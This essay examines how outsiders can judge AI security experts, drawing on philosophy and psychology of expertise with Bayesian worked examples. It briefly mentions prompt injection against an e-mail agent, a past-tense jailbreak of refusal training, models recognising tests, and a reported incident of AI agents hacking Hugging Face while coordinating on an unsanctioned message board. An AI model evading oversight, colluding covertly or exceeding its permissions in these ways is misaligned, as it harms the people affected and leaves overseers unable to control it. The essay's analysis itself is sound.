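# How to judge expertise in AI security when no one has a long track record

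## What is AI security, and why is it hard to tell who understands it?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems from attack, dealing with attacks that use AI, and preventing harm by AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. Many now work as agents, which also run commands, browse the web or send email with little supervision. Governments, companies and researchers all need advice about securing these systems, and they take it largely from people whose judgment nobody has had much chance to test. This makes AI security a hard case both for philosophers, who have long asked how a layperson should choose between experts, and for psychologists, who have studied which experts deserve trust.

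Not everyone defines the field so broadly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits the term to a system's resilience against intentional attack. Cisco (2025), the network-equipment company, notes that people use "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. It uses the first for protecting systems and the second for keeping their behaviour in line with human values. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidelines in December 2025 that match the first two parts of the broad definition: securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. By 2026 NIST had renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, goes further. The risks in its *Our Research Agenda* include both criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and AI systems that take harmful action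 without meaningful human oversight. The broad definition suits a question about expertise because the same people often advise on all of it, and skill in one part need not carry over to another.

A few terms come from older computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working demonstration that someone can use a vulnerability. A red team is a group of people or AI systems that attacks a system, at the owner's request, to find its flaws.

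Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to read and answer its customers' e-mail. An expert on protecting AI systems might claim that nobody can make the agent forward account details by hiding instructions in a message, a trick called prompt injection. An expert on AI in attacks might claim that a criminal without training could use a public model to break into the bank's network. And someone who studies misbehaving systems might claim that the agent, left alone overnight, will not switch off its own activity log to get a job finished. None of these is fanciful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. As for systems that go their own way, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*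 (2026) concerns a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents belonging to OpenAI carried it out over several days and coordinated it on a message board that nobody had sanctioned. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews their makers' claims about risk.)

The bank has to hire somebody to test its agent. If it hires badly, it loses the fee and, more seriously, gets a clean report, believes it, and connects the agent to real accounts. A government official deciding whether to regulate has a different problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks locking in a useless or harmful rule, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. An adviser who is too alarmed pushes the official to act too early, and one who is too calm pushes the official to wait too long. The official may not find out which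 mistake they made until years later.

A researcher is closer to the subject but still has to take most of it on trust, and risks losing time if that trust is misplaced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous capabilities and tendencies in AI systems. Some of those studies tried to measure whether models know what they are and what situation they are in. The paper concluded that such tests could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text, so a researcher who spent a year building on one of those scores may have been studying memorisation instead.

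The official, the bank and (outside a narrow specialty) the researcher are all novices, meaning they must choose between experts without being able to judge the subject directly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use. Most people would first ask for one of these, a track record of past judgments checked against what turned out to be true, but people in AI security usually don't have much of one.

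### Why track records are short

The most obvious reason is that AI systems change quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe the best systems as improving significantly from month to month. In early 2026 they estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that rate, a judgment about what agents cannot do soon goes out of date. Studies become outdated too. Uuk and colleagues graded evidence from systems available up to the middle of 2025, and by the time their assessment appeared in October 2026, they described those systems as a generation behind.

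So a good record with last year's models may not show that someone understands today's. Some regulators, for instance, decide which models need scrutiny by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers then found that they could make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and Bengio and colleagues warn that training thresholds may work less well as a result. Someone who had correctly learned to judge a model's capability by the computing used to train it would now be misled. Some older knowledge still applies. The aims that Cisco takes over from traditional security, keeping information confidential, intact and available, are decades old and apply to the bank's agent as they did to its mainframe. But a novice can't easily tell which parts of an expert's knowledge are out of date.

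Confidentiality hides more of the record. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it worked from an unredacted copy that the public did not have. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on non-public material, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Readers can follow METR's published reasons but can't see everything behind them, so they have trouble judging either METR or Anthropic. For the Hugging Face investigation, three people worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, access that few potential critics will get. AISI, a government body, says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its full methods.

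Then there are the events that matter most, which are rare or have never happened. Nobody can responsibly release a dangerous system to see whether people could regain control of it. Uuk and colleagues suspect that for the most dangerous properties this sets a ceiling on the evidence anyone will ever have. They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" on the studies so far, and they are careful to add that the label describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is no estimate of probability. (An adviser who quotes it to an official as "unlikely" has misread it.)

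Finally, attackers adapt. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got round this training simply by putting the request in the past tense. An expert who correctly judges a safeguard sound may be wrong a few days later because someone has published a new attack, and it isn't obvious how to score that judgement fairly. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can also now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

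### When experience produces skill

If an expert has no long track record, a novice can still ask whether the expert's work was the kind people learn from. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes a consensus among psychologists since the 1990s that expertise in decision making is real but develops only under identifiable conditions.

The best-known statement of those conditions is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree about them. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one course of action and found that it was good enough. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do, but statistics later showed that the assessments had almost no value. Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition can be trusted only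 if the environment is regular, so that cues a person could notice have stable relationships with what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Experienced nurses in newborn wards meet both conditions and can sometimes spot an infection before a blood test does, while traders who pick individual stocks do not meet both, however long they trade.

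An expert's confidence can't substitute for a track record. Kahneman and Klein found that people have no reliable way to sense whether their own intuitions are sound, so a sincere, experienced expert can be certain and still be wrong.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had come to a similar view by asking why some researchers kept finding brilliant experts and others kept finding bad ones. He concluded that they had studied different kinds of work. Competence depends on knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, but also on whether the task has suitable characteristics, which researchers had neglected. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, he found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses,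 physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, since an auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but much weaker at sensing fraud. Experts performed better where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing they were judging stayed the same.

Finding flaws in ordinary software fits these conditions well. The tester tries an input, sees within seconds whether the program crashes, and can repeat this thousands of times. The same code given the same input mostly does the same thing, and an exploit that works is about as clear as feedback gets. But a tester who wrongly reports that a system has no serious flaws may not learn of the mistake for years, or ever, because whoever finds the missed flaw may keep quiet about it. Practice therefore trains people to find flaws much better than it trains them to judge that none remain, and that judgment is often what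 the bank is paying for.

Language models make problems even harder to find, because a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it. A tester who predicted good behaviour would then keep seeing that prediction confirmed. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where feedback misleads. The example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease himself.

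Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe meets almost none of the conditions for learning a skill. Forecasters have no series of past cases to practise on, and feedback comes late and may be impossible to interpret. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they defined as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face hack some months later probably doesn't contradict that judgement under their definition, since it ended and investigators were soon going through what the agents had done. A critic could answer that agents conspiring for days on a secret message board are just what a worried person would have predicted. Both sides can count the event as evidence for their view, so it probably won't teach either of them much.

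However, the two conditions concern intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without conscious reasons. People who estimate catastrophes usually give arguments, and an argument can be good even if its author has had no practice. They can also break the problem into parts. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a nuclear disaster by dividing it into smaller events that engineers could observe, giving each a probability and combining them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) takes that study as an inspiration, but points out that the method requires people to specify failures in advance, which they can't do for the most advanced AI. It also reports that it is difficult to get specialists to give probabilities that match how often the events happen.

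The reply is partly right. People do get quick feedback on some of the smaller questions, such as whether a model can write a working exploit, and may have real skill at answering them. They get none on others, such as what a much more capable successor would do if it had the chance to escape supervision. A novice should not assume that someone skilled at the first kind of question is also skilled at the second. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise". They think it is the norm among professionals, and say that professionals find its boundaries as hard to see as onlookers do.

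### How much one piece of evidence is worth

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Say the bank believes one in four of the testers it might hire is competent. It gives a candidate a week to attack a copy of its agent. Suppose 80% of competent testers would find a working exploit, and 20% of incompetent ones would too, through luck or a borrowed tool. The likelihood ratio of an exploit is 80 divided by 20, or 4.

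To see what that does, imagine 100 candidates. Of the 25 competent ones, 20 succeed; of the 75 others, 15 do. So 20 of the 35 who succeed are competent, and the bank's confidence in a successful candidate should rise from 25% to about 57%. The general rule works in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Here the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, however impressive the evidence felt. If 60% of competent testers have a confident manner and 50% of incompetent ones do, the ratio is 1.2, and the bank should raise its estimate from 25% to about 29%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it adds new information, so two exploits from the same borrowed tool count for little more than one.

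One forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year, and another puts it at 5%. If five years pass without a catastrophe, that outcome had a probability of about 95% under the first forecast and about 77% under the second, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the first is again only about 1.2. The ratio would reach 4 only after about 34 years without a catastrophe, whereas the tester's exploit produced that ratio in a week.

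## What can an outsider go on when experts disagree?

Suppose the bank asks two consultants whether its e-mail agent is ready for real accounts. Ann says it is, but Ben says a customer could still hide an instruction in a message and make the agent forward account details. Both seem knowledgeable, and nobody at the bank can tell who is right by examining the agent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and asks whether a layperson can have good reason to trust one expert more than a rival without becoming an expert too. The question goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who is only pretending.

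The paper was partly a reply to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Hardwig thought that people could still gain knowledge from their doctors. But a patient doesn't have the doctor's reasons for a diagnosis, and usually couldn't weigh them even if the doctor explained them. Goldman agrees with that, but answers that the patient can have reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons. Similarly, a juror who did not see the crime can find out which eyewitness was there and whose eyesight is better. If you sat in a parked car with your eyes shut while somebody nearby described the passing traffic, you would probably believe the description until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold.

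Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and who believes what but may be wrong about the main questions. The bank can fairly easily confirm that Ben is an expert in the weaker sense by checking that he has read the research, but it wants to hire an expert in the stronger sense.

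He then lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Judging the arguments

Goldman calls an expert's statement "esoteric" if an outsider can't check it and "exoteric" if an outsider can. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. Ben says that the agent's filter misses an instruction split across two messages, and Ann says that the developer trained the latest model to ignore such tricks. The bank's managers understand both claims, but they can't check either one or tell how strongly it would support the conclusion if it were true. So they can rarely get "direct argumentative justification", which means believing a conclusion because you can see for yourself that the premises are true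 and that they support it.

"Indirect argumentative justification" is less demanding for the managers. Say Ben has a rebuttal for every point Ann makes, while Ann never answers any of Ben's. The managers can't judge the rebuttals, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that Ben knows more. They infer from his performance that he has more expertise, and from his expertise that he is more likely to be right. Either inference can fail, and Goldman calls the pattern a non-conclusive indicator. He puts even less weight on quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give those too. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it. Consultants who sell security to customers who can't check the work seem to be in roughly that position.

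Levy (2024) is harsher in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Language models have made this preparation easy. Ann can ask one for a fluent reply to each of Ben's objections and have them all by morning, whether or not she understands them.

That doesn't make the debate worthless, but it changes what the bank should look for. Suppose 95% of consultants who are right can produce a plausible reply to a given objection, and 90% of those who are wrong can too. A reply then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and tells the bank almost nothing. A failure to reply has a ratio of 5 to 10, or 0.5, so it halves the odds that the consultant is right. On numbers like these, one objection that someone keeps avoiding tells a novice more than ten good answers do. (There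 are innocent reasons for silence, though. In AI security a confidentiality agreement may prevent the better-informed expert from answering.)

### Counting heads

If the bank can't choose between Ann and Ben, it could ask ten more people and go with the majority. Goldman objects that the ten may not be separate sources. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but hearing from them adds nothing once you have heard from the guru.

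He shows this with likelihood ratios. Suppose the bank starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious flaw. An expert has a 0.8 probability of reporting a flaw if there is one, and a 0.4 probability if there isn't. The second figure is high because experts who sell repairs have some reason to raise false alarms. When Ben reports a flaw, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. The odds of a flaw go from 1:1 to 2:1, and the bank's confidence that there is one rises from 50% to 67%.

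Now Carla says there is a flaw as well. The ratio for the two reports together is

ratio for Ben's report × (chance that Carla agrees with Ben if there is a flaw ÷ chance that she agrees with Ben if there isn't)

If Carla has done her own tests and is as good as Ben, the part in brackets is again 0.8 divided by 0.4. The odds become 4:1 and the bank's confidence rises to 80%. Ten such experts would take the odds to 1,024:1. But if Carla repeats whatever Ben says, she is certain to agree with him in both cases, so the part in brackets is 1 divided by 1. The bank's confidence then stays at 67%, even if ten people repeat Ben.

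Goldman points out that Carla's opinion can add nothing even if she copies Ben imperfectly. If she repeats his view 40% of the time, at random, the bracket is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is still 1. Her opinion counts only if she is more likely to agree with Ben when he is right than when he is wrong. She could do that by running her own tests or by reading his report critically. Suppose she always accepts a correct report and catches half of the mistaken ones. The bracket is then 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so in this example a careful reader's opinion adds as much evidence as that of someone who repeats the whole investigation.

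A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose ten people repeat Ben's claim of a flaw, and two others, who have each tested the agent separately, find none. Such an expert reports no flaw with probability 0.2 if there is one and 0.6 if there isn't, a ratio of one third. Multiplying the earlier odds of 2:1 by one third twice gives 2:9. The bank should therefore put the chance of a flaw at about 18%, even though eleven of the thirteen people say there is one. Similarly, Goldman says he wouldn't tell a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists if the creationists turned out to be more numerous.

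### How many separate opinions are there in AI security?

AI security probably has far fewer independent opinions than it has experts. Many specialists work for one of a few AI companies, or used to, and others depend on the same funders. They read the same papers and use the same published tests. These shared influences can make their opinions less independent even if nobody copies anybody else. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for two people in one field to have been influenced by the same third person.

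Agreement among experts adds little evidence when they all rely on the same method. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a certain chicken is male, you should still be only 90% sure, even if they each discovered the method separately, because once you knew what one of them thought you could have predicted the rest. By the same reasoning, if ten firms run the same public collection of attacks against the bank's agent and none breaks in, the bank has learned little more than it would have from one firm. The other nine results mostly confirm that the first firm ran the attacks properly.

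Agreement also counts for less when people rely on the same sources. Most people's opinions about why the agents in the Hugging Face hack behaved as they did must rest on what METR's three investigators reported and what OpenAI has published. If a hundred commentators agree on an explanation, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions would be. If the hundred or so experts behind *International AI Safety Report 2026* were free to criticize each other's drafts, their agreement is worth much more than one opinion, though still less than a hundred independent ones.

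A second opinion can still be useful when both advisers have the same employer. If Ben's colleague would back him 90% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is 1.125, and the colleague's support raises the bank's confidence from 67% to 69%. The bank has to guess those percentages, but it can at least ask each adviser what they examined that the others had not.

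An outsider can also look for advisers who approach the subject differently. The philosopher Jack Wright distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts who have different perspectives. He argues that a group benefits from both, because both widen the range of criticism and make a mistaken consensus less likely. He also warns against equating autonomy with probabilistic independence. Two testers with the same training may each decide carefully for themselves and still overlook the same flaw.

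### Coady's objection

David Coady, another philosopher, thinks that this undervalues the followers' opinions. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion which depends wholly on someone else's can still add evidence. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, explains that his argument relies on people who are good at recognising experts. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts a cold day and several sensible people believe it only because the forecaster said so. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather. If they trust this forecaster because they know how earlier forecasts turned out, their trust is evidence that the forecast is sound.

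Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and describes how Coady applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would have chosen those colleagues over the dissenters, and climate scientists are well placed to know whose work is good.

The bank's figures of 0.8 and 0.4 were averages across consultants. Suppose half of all consultants are competent and half are not. Both sorts report a flaw with probability 0.8 if there is one, but if there isn't, the competent ones report one with probability 0.1 and the others with probability 0.7. The bank doesn't know which sort Ben is, so his report has a ratio of 2. Then Carla, who can tell the two sorts apart and would never repeat an incompetent consultant, repeats what Ben says without having looked at the agent herself.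 The bank now knows that Ben is competent, so the ratio for his report rises to 8 and the bank's confidence in the flaw goes from 67% to 89%.

This is consistent with Goldman's formula, since Carla is now more likely to agree with Ben when he is right. Barnett makes a similar point about a student who copies a classmate's exam answer after checking that the classmate is reliable. The copied answer gives you evidence beyond the check itself only if you didn't already know that the classmate had passed. So nine more colleagues who know Ben as well as Carla does would leave the bank at 89%.

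So it matters why people defer to someone. The forecaster's admirers have seen many forecasts come true or fail. Few people in AI security have such a record, so those who repeat Ben's opinions may never have seen him proved right about anything. They may defer to him because they like how he writes or have heard that somebody important trusts him, which would make them more like the guru's followers. Coady's argument works best in the parts of the field where colleagues have watched each other's exploits succeed and fail.

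### Interests, credentials and past record

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than anything else about them. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs by source of funding. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

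Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs that already look good, so the gap doesn't prove that their money changed anyone's conclusions. But to see how bad it could be, suppose that both groups studied equally good drugs, that the nonprofit studies were always right, and that the company studies never condemned a good drug. Then 38% of the drugs were bad, and the company studies caught only about 13% of those. A company study that did not reach an unfavourable conclusion would raise the chance that the drug was good from 62% to just 65%, while an unfavourable conclusion would show that the drug was bad. More generally, a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest.

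In AI security, it is not always obvious which way a person's interests might bias them. If the developer of the bank's agent pays Ann, she has a reason to report that it is safe. Ben has a reason to find problems if he also sells the repairs. An employee of an AI company may gain from calling its systems safe, and also from calling them alarmingly powerful. A researcher who depends on grants to study a danger has a reason to think it serious. When both sides have something to gain, the novice should trust both a little less, but this may not help in choosing between them. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders, and then asking more people in the field won't reveal the exaggeration.

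Credentials and other appraisals let an outsider rely indirectly on the judgment of more experts. Goldman treats a degree or professional licence as a kind of agreement, since the people who award it must be satisfied that the candidate knows their methods and accepts what they consider the basic facts. If the certifiers all learned from the same source, their certificates are no more independent of one another than the opinions of a guru's followers. Whether people with credentials are more accurate has to be measured separately.

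Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. But to score past answers you need to know the right ones, and a novice by definition doesn't. Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps making such claims early and turning out to be right must have some way of knowing that other people lack.

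A correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess when there are many possible answers. Anyone can guess right on a yes-or-no question half the time, but few people will guess the one repair that gets a broken air conditioner running, and the owner can feel the cold air without understanding the machine. Likewise, few people will guess the exact message that makes the bank's agent hand over a test account, and an outsider can see that it worked. Goldman adds that one verified expert can vouch for others or train them, so a few good records might support trust in many people who have none. That would help a young field a great deal if the people with records are also good at judging and teaching, which are different skills from finding flaws.

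### Can a novice apply these tests?

Levy thinks that philosophers should give up on the problem. He doesn't deny that the five kinds of evidence are useful, and he says that people already rely on them, but he argues that applying them in a serious dispute takes expertise. To discount a consensus as groupthink, you have to know how much specialists in that field should rely on each other, which varies even between neighbouring subfields. To discount a study because of who funded it, you have to know which funding distorts research. The tobacco industry paid for studies of real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and an outsider reading one might have seen nothing wrong with it. Track records can also mislead. If your new brake pads work, you know that your mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether you needed them.

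Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their field, as a virologist might in judging whether a lockdown's benefits exceeded its costs. They generally regard such judgments as unreliable. Levy asks why a novice who settles a dispute between experts should do any better than a trespassing expert. Watson (2025) also argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

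Levy argues that people use the five tests to extend trust they already have. When two people check experts' credentials, the one who trusts the well-known universities will trust their professors, while the one who trusts a dissident institute will trust its fellows. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can therefore apply every test conscientiously and still believe the wrong expert. The danger is greatest in what C. Thi Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which only an expert can tell who the experts are.

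One of the journal's reviewers defended the tests. The reviewer suggested that an outsider can look at how the two sides train and cite each other, because real experts belong to a tradition that goes back generations and unreliable dissenters do not. Levy grants that this exposes cranks but doubts that it exposes sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with excellent credentials and blame gatekeeping for their lack of citations. The reviewer's test would be even weaker in AI security, because research on today's AI agents is only a few years old and even the best people in it can't have a long tradition behind them.

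Still, his pessimism seems to fit old disputes better than new ones. He has in mind arguments that have gone on for years, such as the one over climate change, and he reasons that if the record were easy to read, people would have read it and stopped arguing. But many disputes in AI security are only months old, and there may be easy evidence that nobody has collected yet. Extending trust is also valuable. If the bank has good reason to trust its own engineers, and they watch Ben's attack succeed against a copy of the agent, then the bank has good reason to believe Ben about that attack.

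Levy himself would focus on institutions. When people began trading with strangers whose reputations they didn't know, they developed trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules so that buyers could rely on some public sign of quality. He wants similar institutions for knowledge, so that experts who look trustworthy more often are trustworthy. He admits this is hard to do without giving governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

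### Can the bank pay its way out?

John Wentworth argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) that even a rich buyer needs to be able to judge experts and can't simply hire the most expensive one. His example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, a dairy farmer protected his wife and children against the disease by giving them cowpox, a milder infection. The king could have paid almost any price for the farmer's knowledge, but thousands of healers claimed to offer some protection, and he had no way to tell which of them was right.

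A higher fee attracts both people who can do the work and people who only say they can. If one in four testers is competent and a bank doubles the fee it offers, it may get twice as many applicants, with the same one in four competent. The proportion could even fall, since pretenders have less to lose by switching to whatever pays best. The bank's staff could learn the subject first, which would help somewhat, but they would have to choose a teacher, and some people who teach security are wrong about it.

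An outsider with money can pay for tests. The king could have paid for a trial that gave some volunteers cowpox and others the healers' remedies, then counted who caught smallpox. He wouldn't have needed to understand why cowpox worked. But someone at court would have had to think of the trial, run it honestly, and include an unknown farmer's remedy among the thousands on offer. The bank is better placed because it can pay several candidates to attack a copy of its agent for a week, and seeing that an attack has worked is much easier than devising one.

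But a test only covers what the buyer thought to test. The bank might pay for a week of testing with instructions hidden in e-mails and hire the candidate who finds the most, when the real weakness is an old password that lets anyone log in as the agent. An expert would have told the bank to look there first, but the bank would have needed to know which expert to ask.

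## Which claims in AI security can a non-expert check?

Goldman's advice to look for statements that an outsider can eventually verify is much easier to follow for some claims in AI security than for others. If Ben writes an e-mail that makes a copy of the bank's agent hand over a test account, the managers can watch it happen. But no demonstration can confirm Ann's claim that no e-mail will ever do that.

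### Obvious subjects, subtle subjects and islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject "obvious" if an ordinary adult can see whether the people who practise it succeed. Axe-throwing is an extreme example, since anyone can give a supposed expert an axe and see whether they hit the target. Aeronautical engineering also counts. Hardly anyone can follow an engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the field and the licences it gives its members. In a "subtle" subject, outsiders can't see success or failure. Nguyen's examples include abstract expressionist painting and number theory, and he admits that he couldn't tell a good number theory proof from computer-generated nonsense.

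A subtle subject may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on its results, and everyone can see that reactors and bombs work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this kind of check "indirect calibration". A subject with no such link is isolated, and one that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island. Nguyen suspects that morality and aesthetics are islands. He also allows for "cognitive swamps", near-islands where tests and links exist but are too obscure for outsiders to use for a time. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

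Some claims in AI security are easier for a non-expert to check than others. Writing exploits is obvious in Nguyen's sense, because a non-expert can see whether an exploit works. Safe software design is harder to judge, but exploits provide some evidence, because a bad design gives attackers a way in. A non-expert probably can't reliably check predictions about how a much more capable model will treat its operators. Today's models provide some evidence, such as the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face hack, but an outsider can't tell how much of it will apply to more capable models.

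Skill at writing exploits doesn't show that someone is right about future AI models, because an exploit written today works just as well if the person who wrote it is wrong about the models of 2030. Reactors, by contrast, are evidence for particle physics because their designers depend on it.

People who have no independent way of discovering their mistakes have to choose advisers using the same judgment that they want the advisers to correct. Nguyen calls the possible result a runaway echo chamber. Suppose an official is sure that worries about rogue AI are science fiction. Advisers who clearly explain why will seem the most sensible, and they will recommend others like themselves. A colleague who starts out frightened will choose advisers who share that fear. Both will have consulted widely, and both will end up surer than they began. They can't settle the matter by asking the best experts,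 because they disagree about who those are. This can happen even when nobody is lazy or dishonest, which is why Nguyen finds it more frightening than the echo chambers that partisan media build on purpose.

Another philosopher, Michael Cholbi, had concluded that moral experts are useless, since only people who don't need their advice can recognise them. Nguyen thinks that goes too far, because most people who want advice already know something. If an academic adviser keeps raising arguments that you hadn't thought of and that, on reflection, you find better than your own, you have grounds to think the adviser knows more than you, even on an island. The bank's engineers or a researcher from a neighbouring specialty could judge Ben this way.

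This doesn't help complete novices, and it makes things worse for people whose judgment is already badly wrong. Listening to everybody equally doesn't seem to help them either. Nguyen cites computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which it worked only if the more confident people were also right more often, and Kahneman and Klein give little reason to expect that they are.

### Nobody can observe that a system is secure

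Even an exploit is obvious only when it works. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from this asymmetry. Breaking into a system shows that it is insecure, but if nobody has broken in, the system may be secure or the break-in may not have happened yet. No observation can rule out the second possibility, because a claim of security is partly about the future.

A good example is curl, a program that transfers data over networks and runs on more than 30 billion devices. In May 2026 its lead developer said that Anthropic's model Mythos had found just one vulnerability in it. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that other organisations kept looking, and that a release in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including one that had been there for 25 years.

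People trust bridges even though no engineer can prove by observation that a bridge will never fall. That kind of trust is harder to justify in AI security because attackers, unlike the wind, deliberately look for the weakest point.

Herley's main argument is about the advice that experts give. Let Y be the set of all systems that will never suffer a bad outcome. Ben tells the bank that it needs a second AI model to screen every incoming e-mail, and that no agent without a screen is secure. Let X be the set of agents that have one. Ben is saying that X is necessary for security, which means that everything in Y is also in X. To refute him, the bank would have to find something that is in Y but not in X, an agent that has no screen and will never suffer a break-in. Nobody can ever observe that a system belongs to Y, so no possible observation refutes Ben. If the bank does without a screen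 for ten years and nothing happens, he can say that it has been lucky so far. (Herley mentions that he had used a six-character password at a major online shop for fifteen years without incident.)

Suppose Ann says that a screen is sufficient, meaning that every screened agent will resist attack. A single successful attack on a screened agent would prove her wrong.

An adviser who calls things insecure is much less likely to be embarrassed than one who calls them secure. After twenty years, the first adviser may seem never to have been wrong. A novice comparing their records should therefore ask how many of each adviser's claims could have been proved wrong.

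The same asymmetry makes security rules pile up. A new attack can show that the old rules were not enough, but nothing can show that a rule is unnecessary. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Somebody with 100 accounts and passwords of 40 random bits each would have to remember about 4,525 bits, including which password goes with which account, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Since experts can't test the rules, they have to judge whose assumptions are more plausible, and Herley cites a survey of 231 experts that found great variation in which advice they considered important. So the bank shouldn't be too impressed if Ben gives it a long list of recommendations.

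Ben might claim only that a screen improves security. Herley answers that this is no easier to refute unless Ben says what difference the bank should expect to see. If banks with and without screens do equally well, Ben can say that the screen is a backup that hasn't been needed, that attackers found an easier way in, or that such attacks are too rare to show up in the figures. He may well be right about the last. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a fair comparison would probably need millions of users and several years.

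Without learning any computer science, a non-expert can ask for a claim with conditions and a date. For example, the bank can test "If you offer $20,000, somebody will get a test account out of it within 30 days" for a known price, whereas no test could disprove "Your agent is insecure". The conditions have to be precise. Herley warns against phrases like "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because if no attack succeeded, Ben could always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

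A failed attack by a good tester can still be some evidence of security, since Herley's argument is about proof. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats counterexamples as the way the field makes progress. Somebody claims that a system is secure, somebody else finds an exception, and the next claim takes account of it. This account is modeled on Karl Popper's view that scientific theories advance when people try to refute them. However, Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" means in computer security research.

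### What a proof adds

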